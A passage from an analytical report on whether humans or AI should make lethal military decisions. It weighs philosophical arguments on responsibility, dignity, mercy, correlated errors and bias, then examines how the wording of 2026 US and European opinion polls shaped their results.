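More time would help people get past their first associations. In 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and researchers at the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland on AI in society at large, which met in person for four full days. In four days, a panel on military AI could question a targeting officer, a lawyer and an engineer before discussing the launcher case, and its members could record their answers privately at the beginning and the end. By then they would know much more than most voters, so their final answers would show what people think after studying the problem and could not replace a poll of the public.

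## Testing the reasons people give for keeping a human

The Estonian man who thought it immoral for a machine to decide to end a life expressed principled opposition, which does not depend on how well the machine performs. The woman who would have trusted a machine that could tell everybody apart expressed conditional opposition, which depends on expected results, such as errors, casualties or what rivals do.

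The International Committee of the Red Cross divides the arguments in much the same way, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Some objections rest on the limits of the technology, which may change, while others would apply however capable it became. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who had earlier reported on these weapons to the UN Human Rights Council, frames the division as two questions in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017): "can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

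Suppose testers have proved that, out of 1,000 civilian vehicles, trained crews misclassify 20 as military and a weapon's software misclassifies 10. Anyone who still wants a human to make the final decision needs a reason other than the crews' skill at recognising vehicles.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Both the British and the Estonian groups wanted somebody to answer for mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases an argument against autonomous weapons on the same demand. His *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom to charge when an AI does it.

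Sparrow's first premise is that nobody may fight by means that typically leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin and leaves their relatives without an answer. The second premise is that truly autonomous weapons do this. Programmers cannot predict what such a weapon will do after it learns from experience, and a commander's orders influence its choices without determining them. No court can punish a machine that cannot suffer. If the machine could suffer, its own side would have to grieve for it as for a soldier, so sending it into battle would not spare that side a loss.

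The claim about control has a more general source in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which argues that people are responsible only for what they knew enough about and could have done differently. Operators normally meet these conditions because the manual describes what the machine will do. But a machine that changes its own rules while working no longer matches its manual. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own camera images which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do that, and the programmer never saw the images it learned from.

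Matthias also considers having an expert check every result from cancer-diagnosis software, but dismisses the idea because the software is meant for places without a pathologist. Similarly, no one is available to check the decisions of a drone cut off by jamming, but a commander is available to check the launcher strike.

The usual reply is that whoever deploys the weapon accepts the risk. Sparrow grants this for the weapons of 2007, which he compares to artillery shells that may land off target. He thinks holding the deployer responsible becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, and he compares such machines to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them. Simpson and Müller (2016) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried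 out. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that a commander chooses whether to activate the weapon and can foresee that it may make errors.

This reply works best when deploying the weapon was itself reckless. Kony had no excuse for arming children, but a commander who chooses software with half the crews' error rate does not look negligent, and foreseeing that the software will make some error is very different from foreseeing a particular one. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody might be to blame for some civilian deaths caused by a properly tested and properly used weapon. They argue that every engineered system has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or law requires of it. If a properly built bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Whoever fielded the weapon could still owe compensation.

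In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest instead that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A defence minister, for example, might sign a statement accepting responsibility for everything a weapon does. That would answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since the minister volunteered, but the signature does not prove that the minister had criminal intent.

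Criminal law has difficulty with such cases too. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, set out for the International Criminal Court in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, commanders can be held responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that this may fail because software cannot form criminal intent and a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carried out the attack. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", for which states, not individuals, would be liable. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command,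 as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, but that principle does not create a criminal offence.

Better accuracy does not remove the demand for responsibility. The software still gets ten vehicles wrong, and the relatives of anyone killed in them can ask who is responsible. The demand is a matter of principle, but most people who make it should oppose machine decisions only conditionally, because a state could name a responsible officer for each deployment, keep records and pay compensation. Only those who think a person must judge each strike have a reason to reject machine decisions under any such rules. Human approval doesn't guarantee responsibility either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the computer is wrong, the pilot made the final decision but may not deserve the blame.

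### Judgement and mercy

The software in the example may correctly identify the rocket launcher, but a test on civilian vehicles does not measure how well it would decide whether the strike is worth the danger to the nearby clinic. Defenders of human judgement argue that this decision requires understanding the situation and what the loss would mean, and that software lacks this understanding. Heyns argues that autonomous weapons can seem to obey the law because a commander has already made the legal judgement, for example by sending them only to an area without civilians.

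The strongest objection is that human judgement is often poor. Heyns himself calls human compliance with the law of war "appallingly low". He proposes a version of the Turing test in which experts try to tell the results of human targeting from those of machine targeting. If officers and software both assessed a hundred cases like the clinic, and experts who did not know the source preferred the software's decisions, this argument for a human would be much weaker. The argument therefore supports conditional opposition, and claims about what software cannot understand need to be retested regularly.

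*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes a principled version of the argument, in which the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser claim that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. The paper rejects both claims as grounds for thinking the weapons wrong in principle. The first was always vulnerable, because Matthias had already pointed out in 2004 that neural networks can learn distinctions their trainers cannot write down. Better performance would not answer the second, but its defenders have to explain why a correct decision to spare the clinic is worse when it is made without a good motive.

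Mercy is harder to test. A soldier may decline to shoot an enemy they may legally kill, perhaps because the enemy is very young or running away. Some Estonians preferred human opponents for this reason. Programmers could tell a weapon not to fire on anyone who is retreating, but mercy is often an exception that nobody planned. However, the discretion to spare someone also allows a soldier to take revenge, and we can't tell which happens more often from the fact that misidentifications are halved. A person who values mercy because it saves lives should change their mind if revenge proves more common. Someone who thinks every enemy is entitled to face a being capable of mercy is instead making a claim about dignity.

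### The wrong of being killed by a machine's decision

Pekarev's review of scholarly literature found that the main worries were about leaving life-and-death decisions to machines and the legal problems that follow. Heyns supports the first worry by arguing that killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether force is really necessary. In his view, people who program or activate a fully autonomous weapon decide in advance, based on hypothetical situations, and the machine that completes the decision does not understand death. He concludes that using such a weapon violates the rights to life and dignity even of an enemy soldier who is a lawful target. He compares this to letting a computer pass sentence in a criminal court, which he thinks people would reject even if lawyers could not distinguish its rulings from a judge's.

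Heyns wants human deliberation at some point in the process that leads to an attack, but this need not mean that a human approves every shot. He accepts autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

Critics reply that killing with ordinary weapons is no more respectful. A gunner who shells a map coordinate may know nothing about the people there. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe that opponents of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human decides to kill a soldier. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow tried to explain it by what respect for an enemy's humanity requires. He concluded that the case for calling the weapons evil in themselves was weaker than opponents had maintained but still strong enough to justify a ban. A reply in the same journal, also called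 *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner at least chose the place and time of the attack, while the commander of the circling drone did not. But this answer counts equally against landmines, which use no AI. Sparrow accepted this in 2007, writing that part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. So the objection is to killing without a decision about the victim, and AI is one of several ways to do that.

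*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, argues instead that people who delegate such decisions violate the dignity of the living, because they give up their own right and responsibility to think about hard questions of value. This version doesn't need to show that the victim suffers any additional wrong, but it raises the question of why other people should die to preserve that responsibility.

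In the example, keeping the crews for the sake of dignity means wrongly classing ten more civilian vehicles in every thousand. Heyns foresaw that this kind of trade-off would "haunt the debate", and he answered that full autonomy should remain forbidden even if it could save many lives. Anyone who opposes it on principle has to accept that answer. The position is not absurd, since many people also reject torture when told that it would save lives. But a pollster who never mentions the lives that full autonomy might save cannot know whether respondents would still oppose it. The experiments later in the report give some idea of how many would.

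The dignity argument has attracted campaigners partly because better technology cannot refute it. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that if campaigners object only that the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, they will have no objection left once the weapons can. They recommend putting dignity first. This is good advice for choosing an argument that will last, but it does not show that the argument is sound.

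### Errors that nobody can stop

A lower average error rate can conceal a greater risk of disaster. Suppose 100 crews each encounter a different convoy of unmarked ambulances, and each crew has an independent 2% chance of attacking. On average they wrongly attack two convoys, and the chance that they attack all 100 is practically zero. Now replace the crews with 100 drones that run the same software and see the same kind of scene. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the software misclassifies the scene, in which case every drone attacks, and that otherwise none do. The drones average one wrongful attack per operation, half the crews' figure, but they are far more likely to attack all 100 convoys.

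This is the serious form of the argument from error. Its premises are that copies of a system may fail together, that they may do so before anyone notices, and that a human decision gives people a chance to stop the action. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes military systems that may act without communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allied forces' systems, all of which make stopping hard. If two rival systems each treat the other's move as an attack, a border incident may become a battle before either government has discussed it.

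Humans also misread signals and escalate conflicts, and people can die if the response to an incoming missile is delayed. Engineers can reduce the danger, for example by giving units different software or making each weapon stop after two strikes until an officer renews its permission. Opposition on these grounds should weaken if such measures work. However, the permission rule would work partly by giving some decisions back to a human.

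Wars might also become more common if leaders risked fewer of their own soldiers. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists this among the main arguments against autonomous weapons. The argument also applies to remotely piloted drones, so it is a weak reason for insisting on human approval of each strike. That approval would not make a government less tempted to go to war when attacks are cheap and safe for its own soldiers.

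### Bias that the makers build in

Some British participants feared that software would inherit its makers' prejudices. Developers choose the examples a system learns from, and those examples may represent some people badly. Any resulting error then appears in every copy of the system. But human crews have prejudices too, and software is easier to examine. A tester can show it the same truck a thousand times and change only the driver's clothes. The same test would not work on a crew, because they would remember the previous trial.

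The software's better accuracy in the example doesn't settle the matter, because it is an average across all civilian vehicles. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 vehicles belong to herders, who carry rifles to protect their animals, and the other 900 belong to townspeople. The crews misclassify 2% of each group's vehicles, which is 18 of the townspeople's and two of the herders'. The software misclassifies three of the townspeople's vehicles and seven of the herders'. Total errors fall from 20 to ten, but the herders' risk rises from 2% to 7%.

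Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to discuss whether such a change is fair. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Only 11 deaths are expected (1 + 10), but the policy makes a million people less safe for the benefit of everyone else. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions to protect each person affected. Simpson and Müller accept this principle, so even their defence of autonomous weapons would seem to rule out using this software near the herders until its makers had fixed it. The objection is conditional, and the developers could answer it by publishing error rates for each group.

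### The case for letting the machine decide

Sparrow, an opponent of these weapons, also describes the military pressure to build them. As missiles and aircraft become faster, there may be too little time for a human to decide. An enemy can also jam the radio link to a human operator, and a weapon that does not need the link can keep fighting. But a commander can sometimes decide earlier, by limiting the area, period and types of target before communications fail. That works for a minefield at sea but much less well in a town, where civilians may arrive after the commander has set the limits.

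The argument from protection is that a state should not send people to die when a machine can go instead. This supports unmanned weapons more clearly than autonomous ones, because a pilot who controls a drone from another country is already safe. Autonomy protects additional soldiers only where remote control fails or needs people near the front. Critics object that the machines shift danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller reply that we should compare the risk to those civilians with the risk they would face from an all-human force. If the machines lower that risk too, the civilians have no reason to prefer an all-human force merely because the soldiers have gained more.

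Machines do not feel fear, tiredness or a desire for revenge, and Heyns accepts that this could prevent some mistakes and atrocities. A robot that does not need to protect itself can hold fire until it is clear that a man is armed. But it may also carry out an order to massacre prisoners, which some soldiers would refuse to do. The value of this advantage depends on whether unlawful killings come mainly from panic and anger in the field or from deliberate orders, and this may vary between armies.

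The strongest argument for machine decisions is that they may cause fewer wrongful deaths. Simpson and Müller attribute a simple version to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in which the weapons are justified if they cause fewer deaths than human fighting. Their own version requires that civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as technically feasible.

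Halving the error rate does not guarantee that the first condition is met. Suppose crews examine 1,000 civilian vehicles and misclassify 20. If the army uses the software on 3,000 because it is fast and cheap, it will misclassify 30. The danger to civilians has grown by half, even though each judgement is more reliable. A commander who cites the lower error rate should also have to say how many more attacks the system will make possible.

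Sparrow argued that once one country can field weapons that work without human oversight, all the others will have a powerful incentive to do the same. The British official who said that adversaries would not care about a human in the loop made the same argument. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines to show that many states can give up a useful weapon. The precedent is imperfect, since the United States, Russia and China never joined, and inspectors can find a mine more easily than a line of code that removes an approval step. But even if rivals refuse all limits, that justifies only the machine decisions that a country needs to defend itself. For example, an enemy's fast missiles are a reason to automate missile defence, but not a strike on a house that an army has watched for a week.

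### Missile defence, a building and a nuclear launch

In missile defence, the case for letting a machine decide is strong. The target is an object, so the dignity argument barely applies and mercy is irrelevant. A delay of a few seconds may let a missile hit a hospital. Software that makes half as many identification errors would be an improvement, provided that the tests included airliners and friendly aircraft as well as vehicles. Someone must still be accountable, since an interceptor might hit a passenger plane, and the software could still repeat its errors. An officer could partly address both problems by deciding when to switch the system on and which air routes to exclude.

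A commander has more time when the target is a building. Speed matters little unless the people inside are about to leave, and an unmanned aircraft protects its pilot whether or not a human approves the strike. The lower error rate is a good reason to use the software for identification, but it doesn't show whether the attack is worth the harm to the neighbours. The dignity argument applies in full because there are people inside.

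The army could also require the crew and the software to agree on a target. If their errors were independent, the chance of both wrongly classing the same civilian vehicle would be 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000, compared with one in 100 for the software alone, but the army would also miss more targets. Their errors may not be independent, because both may misclassify the same vehicles and a tired officer may just follow the software. Experiments would have to measure how often human approvers catch errors. If they catch even some, Simpson and Müller's second condition becomes a reason to keep a human in the loop, because the risk without one would not be as low as is technically feasible.

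For a nuclear launch, the software's better record on civilian vehicles is almost irrelevant. A nuclear weapon used near a city will kill civilians however accurately anyone identifies the target. The error that matters is mistaking a false alarm for an attack, and nobody can measure its rate well. To be 95% confident that a system fails on fewer than one alarm in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. They could simulate that many but could not know whether the simulations resembled a real crisis. Speed matters here, because a leader may have only minutes to decide, and a government may fear losing its weapons before it can respond. But a mistaken launch could kill millions and bring retaliation, so people whose opposition is conditional would support nearly the same rule as people who object on principle.

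The table lists the main reasons on both sides and evidence that should make people less confident in each.

| Reason | Position it supports | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer | Keep a human; mostly conditional | Courts and inquiries regularly hold commanders or states to account for machine strikes |
| Judgement of context | Keep a human; mostly conditional | Experts who do not know the source prefer the software's decisions in hard cases |
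| Mercy | Keep a human; conditional if the aim is to save lives | Soldiers take revenge more often than they spare lawful targets |
| Dignity | Keep a human; principled | No performance record; only a good argument that accepted weapons treat victims the same way |
| Errors nobody can stop | Keep a human; conditional | Failures stay isolated in large trials with linked and opposing systems |
| Makers' bias | Keep a human; conditional | No group faces more errors than it would from human crews |
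| Speed | Let the machine decide | Humans decide in time in realistic exercises |
| Protection of soldiers | Let the machine decide | Remote control protects them equally well, even under jamming |
| No fear or anger | Let the machine decide | Most unlawful killings follow orders |
| Fewer mistakes | Let the machine decide | Total civilian deaths rise, or humans and software do better together |
| Rivals will not wait | Let the machine decide | Rivals keep to limits that inspectors can check |

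## Counting opinion with polls, and what the wording does to the count

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave American pollsters a reason to ask the public about military AI, and at least four national polls did so between 25 February and 23 March 2026. On questions about targets and killing, the share who favored human decisions or opposed machine ones ranged from 51% to 79%. Differences in the questions probably explain most of that range, since public opinion is unlikely to shift that much in four weeks.

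The 79% comes from the earliest of these polls, which Morning Consult ran for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington. Morning Consult questioned 1,976 US adults online on 25 February, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic but had not yet formally designated it a supply chain risk. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said that a human should "always make the final decision" before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. In the same poll, 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

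"Always" sounds like principled opposition and "not yet" like conditional opposition, but 79% of the sample gave the first answer and 75% gave the second, so at least 54% gave both. Someone with a principled objection can also think that today's software is unreliable, and someone who said "always" may have had only today's software in mind. Morning Consult could have separated the two kinds of opposition by asking the 79% whether they would still want a human if the software made half as many mistakes.

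*Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), the Morning Consult memo behind ITIF's article, quotes only one question in full, about how concerned people were, and paraphrases the rest. So readers cannot tell whether the other 21% wanted machines to have the final say or were just unsure.

### One questionnaire, two conclusions

Nine days later Morning Consult began another poll, this time for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. It surveyed 2,200 US adults from 6 to 8 March. The nonprofit's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) lists every question, every answer option and the weighted number of people who chose it, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

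Four of the ten questions directly addressed who decides to kill. Morning Consult asked whether people agreed that decisions about lethal force in war "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left to AI alone. It asked twice about a rule requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before a military AI system can kill. The answer options ran from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" in one version and from "yes, definitely" to "no, definitely not" in the other. It also asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war, with no human making the final decision.

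| Question | Sided with the human | Sided with the machine | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should lethal decisions involve meaningful human judgement? | 75.5% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Do you support or oppose required human approval? | 72.2% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| Should US policy require human approval? | 73.0% | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Should AI weapons ever decide alone? | 56.8% | 28.7% | 14.5% |

In a survey of 2,200 Americans, nearly three quarters wanted a human to approve lethal force before an AI system can kill, yet almost three in ten would let AI weapons decide alone. A campaigner and a weapons company could each truthfully report the figure that suits them.

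Some of those people must have given answers that fit badly together. Out of every 100 respondents, 29 accepted AI deciding alone and 13 opposed required approval. Even if all 13 were among the 29, another 16 accepted AI deciding alone without opposing a rule that would forbid it. (Anyone who adds up the rounded percentages in the published results will get 12 opponents, and so 17 people, but the counts of 632 and 285 give 16.)

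Those 16 did not necessarily contradict themselves, because 15 in every 100 respondents were unsure about the approval rule, and as many as 15 of the 16 could have been among them. The totals establish only that at least one person in 100 both accepted AI deciding alone and supported the rule. The real number is between one and 29, and finding it would require a table of how each person answered both questions.

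### Why the machine did better on one question

Morning Consult asked two questions about the approval rule, with different answer options and a few words changed, and the results differed by less than one point. Respondents could evidently answer consistently, so something about the question on AI deciding alone shifted about 16 points from the human's side to the machine's. The poll's margin of error is two points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that shift.

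The answer scale may well have distorted the responses. The question begins "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or a no, but the options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It also ends by mentioning a human who makes the final decision, and a hurried respondent might tick "strongly agree" to endorse that. In the printed order, it comes just after the statement about meaningful human judgement, where agreeing was the pro-human answer. Anyone who agreed with both could have supported human control in one answer and opposed it in the next without noticing.

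But misreading would have to be very common to explain the whole shift. If everyone who supported required approval also meant to reject AI deciding alone, more than one in five of them would have had to tick the wrong side.

The word "ever" suggests a more sensible reason. A person can support a general rule of human approval and still want an exception, perhaps for a drone that loses its radio link while defending a surrounded unit. But people who want only rare exceptions would probably choose "somewhat agree", and just over half of those who accepted AI deciding alone (324 of 632) chose "strongly agree". Only 143 people strongly opposed the approval rule.

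Other respondents may have had no settled view and made one up on the spot, guided by whichever words caught their attention. The "not sure" option did not filter them out, since about the same share chose it on all four questions.

The share of Americans who would generally let a weapon decide alone is therefore probably nearer 13% than 29%. A poll for *The Economist* offers indirect evidence for the lower figure. Between 25 and 27 July, YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens about trust in AI, and only 11% trusted it to make ethical decisions, while 73% did not. The evidence is indirect because someone might accept a machine's decision for its speed without trusting its ethics.

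Morning Consult could measure the effect of the wording with an experiment. It could offer a random half of the sample yes-or-no answers and the other half the agree–disagree scale, and separately omit "ever" from the question for a random half. Each comparison would have about 1,100 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of roughly four points.

### Choosing a target and approving a strike

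For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University drew its sample more carefully but asked a vaguer question. Its interviewers telephoned 1,397 US adults on randomly dialled numbers between 19 and 23 March and asked, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" Opponents outnumbered supporters by 51% to 36%, and 13% gave no answer.

"Selecting" a target could mean putting the truck in the launcher example on a list or deciding to destroy it. A respondent who wanted software to nominate targets and a commander to approve them had no way to say so.

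That may be why the parties split so sharply. Among Republicans, 56% supported using AI to select targets, compared with 20% of Democrats, although equal shares of both parties had said in ITIF's poll that a human should make the final decision. The simplest interpretation is that many Republicans want AI to find targets and a human to approve the strikes, which is roughly how the Pentagon describes its current practice. A headline about "partisan division over military AI" could therefore be right about target selection but wrong about the final decision.

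Opposition also varied by age and was highest in Generation Z, the youngest adults, at 69%. Yet in YouGov's July poll, adults under 30 were more likely than older people to trust AI with ethical decisions, although only 22% did. A general question about trust would therefore miss young people's stronger opposition, which may have more to do with the armed forces or war than with AI.

Several pollsters asked instead whether AI companies may restrict how the military uses their products. That question is easy to confuse with who should make the final decision, because autonomous weapons were one of the uses in dispute. In ITIF's poll, 53% favoured letting companies set restrictions and 29% favoured full military access. YouGov (2026) found a smaller lead for the companies, 44% to 25%, in a poll from 6 to 9 March, almost the same days as the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation.

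Republicans account for much of the difference. In ITIF's poll, 43% of them backed the companies' right to set restrictions, compared with 24% in YouGov's. ITIF's question, unlike YouGov's, mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as uses a company might ban. But a change of wording would more likely have moved both parties in the same direction, and Democrats' support was higher in YouGov's poll, at 64% compared with 58% in ITIF's. By March, Trump and Hegseth had publicly taken a side, so some people may have been following their party.

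Americans for Responsible Innovation included a compromise option when it asked what the government should do if a company refused such uses. That option, negotiating limits or safeguards, was chosen by 41% of respondents, while 16% would ban the company from doing business in the country and 12% would force it to allow the uses. The other 31% were not sure, about twice the share who were unsure about requiring human approval. People seem to find it easier to say who should decide to kill than how the government should respond to a company that refuses.

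### Options and arguments inside the question

Answers in ITIF's poll also changed when a middle option was removed. Offered three policies on AI-controlled weapons, 21% of adults chose developing and deploying them, 49% chose researching but not deploying them, and 13% chose no research. Among Republicans, 35% chose deployment and 44% chose research only. But when apparently given only two statements to choose from, 48% of Republicans said that the country must develop these weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries, and 34% said that they should be banned as too dangerous and unethical.

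On one question, 34% of Republicans supported a ban, but at most 21% had chosen neither research nor deployment on the other. So at least 13% wanted a ban in one answer and research or deployment in the other. Most of them probably preferred research only and had to pick a side when that option was missing. A campaign group could quote the 34% as Republican support for a ban, although some of those people also wanted the government to study the weapons.

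Adding an argument to a question does not always change the answers much. ITIF's pollsters also asked whether the country should research AI-controlled weapons, even without deploying them, to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. Agreement was 71%, compared with the combined 70% who had chosen research or deployment when the options did not mention enemies. Such arguments can matter more when respondents are told that rivals are already building the weapons. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which support then rose from 39% to 53%.

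A pollster can also set out both sides before asking. Data for Progress (2026) did this in a March poll of 1,251 people for the campaign group Demand Progress. Respondents read that the Pentagon says it needs unrestricted AI to keep its advantage over countries such as China and Russia, while some AI companies object to weapons that can select and kill targets without human approval. This is fairer than giving only one side, but it ties each argument to an institution. A respondent who dislikes AI companies may reject the restriction for that reason, without considering who should approve a strike.

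### Five countries and a German headline

Beside its story on the British officials, Semafor printed a chart comparing opinion in Germany, France, the United States, Canada and Britain. Public First, a London company, polled the same five countries for Politico in February 2026, so the chart almost certainly shows that poll. Walkden (2026), in *New Polling for POLITICO*, describes the British part as an anonymous online survey of 2,042 adults between 6 and 9 February, weighted by age, gender, region and social grade.

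The *Politico* summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives a total of 10,300 respondents. In Germany, 33% said the government should allow AI systems that make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield even if they were less transparent, while 47% wanted humans to decide. Preference for humans was highest in Britain, at 57%.

Reports disagree about support for AI decisions in the other countries. Kommersant puts it at 26%, but Torre News' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026) reports no more than 22% anywhere outside Germany. Both accounts are second-hand, and the German figures are safer to cite because the two accounts agree on them.

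The phrase about transparency makes even those figures hard to interpret. A German who would accept a machine whose reasoning officers could inspect might reject a less transparent one, and so be counted as preferring humans. The 33% therefore does not measure how many Germans would accept decisions made by more transparent machines.

Torre News also reports that less than half of respondents thought humans should make these decisions, which is true of Germany but not of the other four countries. It doesn't mention that 20% of German respondents chose neither side. Among those who did choose, 59% preferred humans.

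Another German survey found firmer opposition. *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026), a study by acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, used a random sample of 2,009 people and found that Germans accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker. Three in five rejected using AI to control autonomous weapons. Unlike Public First's poll, the survey did not make respondents choose between AI and humans, so the two results may be compatible.

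Torre News suggests that the 33% may indicate a major shift, because a campaign's poll in 2021 found only 19% of Germans in favour of such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019), which then coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported an even lower figure from an older Ipsos poll, in which 14% of Germans supported lethal autonomous weapons, 72% opposed them and 14% were not sure. But Ipsos asked about the use of a type of weapon, whereas Public First asked people to choose between AI and human decisions. German opinion may well have changed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but a pollster would have to repeat the old question to show it.

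The Ipsos polls are still valuable as history because they show that dislike of autonomous weapons was widespread before most people had used a chatbot. In the poll that Human Rights Watch reported, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Ipsos asked again in 28 countries between 20 November 2020 and 8 January 2021, and opinion was mostly against the weapons in all but one, according to Proto Thema. Opposition reached 76% in Sweden and 73% in Turkey. The polls do not show what people think in 2026, or whether those who opposed the weapons would have accepted a human on the loop.

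### What respondents had heard

Many Americans answered these questions without having followed the events behind them. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and only 12% had heard "a lot". Most respondents still gave an opinion. Among people aware of the dispute, 50% thought that penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 35% thought it necessary for national security. ITIF's other figures, apparently for all adults, are 47% and 29%. Familiarity seems to have reduced the undecided share from 24% to 15%, with more of the difference going to the government's side than to the company's.

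Americans had also heard little about AI in the Iran war, months after the war began. In a September 2026 poll by YouGov and the Institute for Global Affairs, a research group at Eurasia Group, only 8% had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the war, and four in ten had heard "nothing at all", according to Mother Jones. By then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer had written that Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Someone who has heard nothing about this may imagine future technology when asked about AI and targets, while a better-informed person thinks of software already in use.

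Quinnipiac's poll gives no support to the idea that Americans oppose military AI mainly because they don't understand AI. In Generation Z, 64% said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and that generation was the most opposed to letting it select targets. In the oldest generation, only 11% said they knew that much, and supporters outnumbered opponents by 47% to 32%. The generations differ in many other ways, though, and people who know about chatbots may not know about targeting.

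Changing how a survey offers "not sure" can also distort comparisons over time. The Institute for Global Affairs used to show the option only to people who tried to skip a question, but in April 2026 it offered it to everyone from the start (Guyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology and Acknowledgements*). That survey sampled 1,000 adults from YouGov's opt-in panel, and the institute gave different respondents different wordings of some questions.

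A question about the defence budget, unrelated to AI, shows how much a trend can change when one poll leaves out unsure respondents and the next includes them. The Institute for Global Affairs' *The New View on American Defense* reports that support for keeping military spending at its current level fell by 22 points in six months to 28%, while support for cutting it rose by seven points to 47%. The earlier figures, which left out the unsure, must have been 50% and 40%. If the new results leave them out too, support for the current level is 33% and support for cuts is 55%, so the fall is 17 points and the rise is 15.

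Even that is not a clean measure of changing opinion, because the institute had also replaced "nearly $1 trillion" with a statement that the budget had passed that sum for the first time, and the Iran war had started in the meantime. Any difference between polls on military AI taken before and after the war may have the same three explanations.

More recent polls have not settled the matter. Public First polled again for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, surveying more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes the questions as being about a pause in AI development and the risk of human extinction. Between 45% and 51% in each country favoured a pause. A person can want to pause the development of more powerful models and still accept today's software in missile defence, so these answers don't measure opinion on whether AI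 should make the final decision. No published poll from autumn 2026 seems to have asked about that directly.

### A checklist for judging a poll

- Who paid for the poll, and which results did they promote? Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, announced the March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation. The press release gives the 75% who wanted meaningful human judgement but not the 29% who accepted AI deciding alone. It also refers to "American voters", although more than a fifth of the sample were not voters. The sponsor did publish the full results, and a poll without them deserves less confidence.

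- Which decision does the question describe? Try answering it for the rocket launcher. If the wording fits both an officer who must approve the strike and an officer who has thirty seconds to cancel it, the result cannot show which arrangement people want.

- Which answers could people choose? Quinnipiac asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Given the option of using both, 81% took it, and only 3% chose the AI alone. A poll that makes people choose between an officer and a machine may hide a similar preference for using both.

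- How many people were unsure, and did the pollster offer that answer from the start? Recalculate the result without them before comparing it with a poll that did not offer the option. A majority that appears only after this recalculation is a majority of those with an opinion, and a headline should say so.

- What had respondents heard beforehand? Look for a question about awareness and for separate results from people who knew about the subject. If their answers differ greatly from everyone else's, the overall figure may change as the news spreads.

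## What changes people's answers: experiments and a nine-country survey

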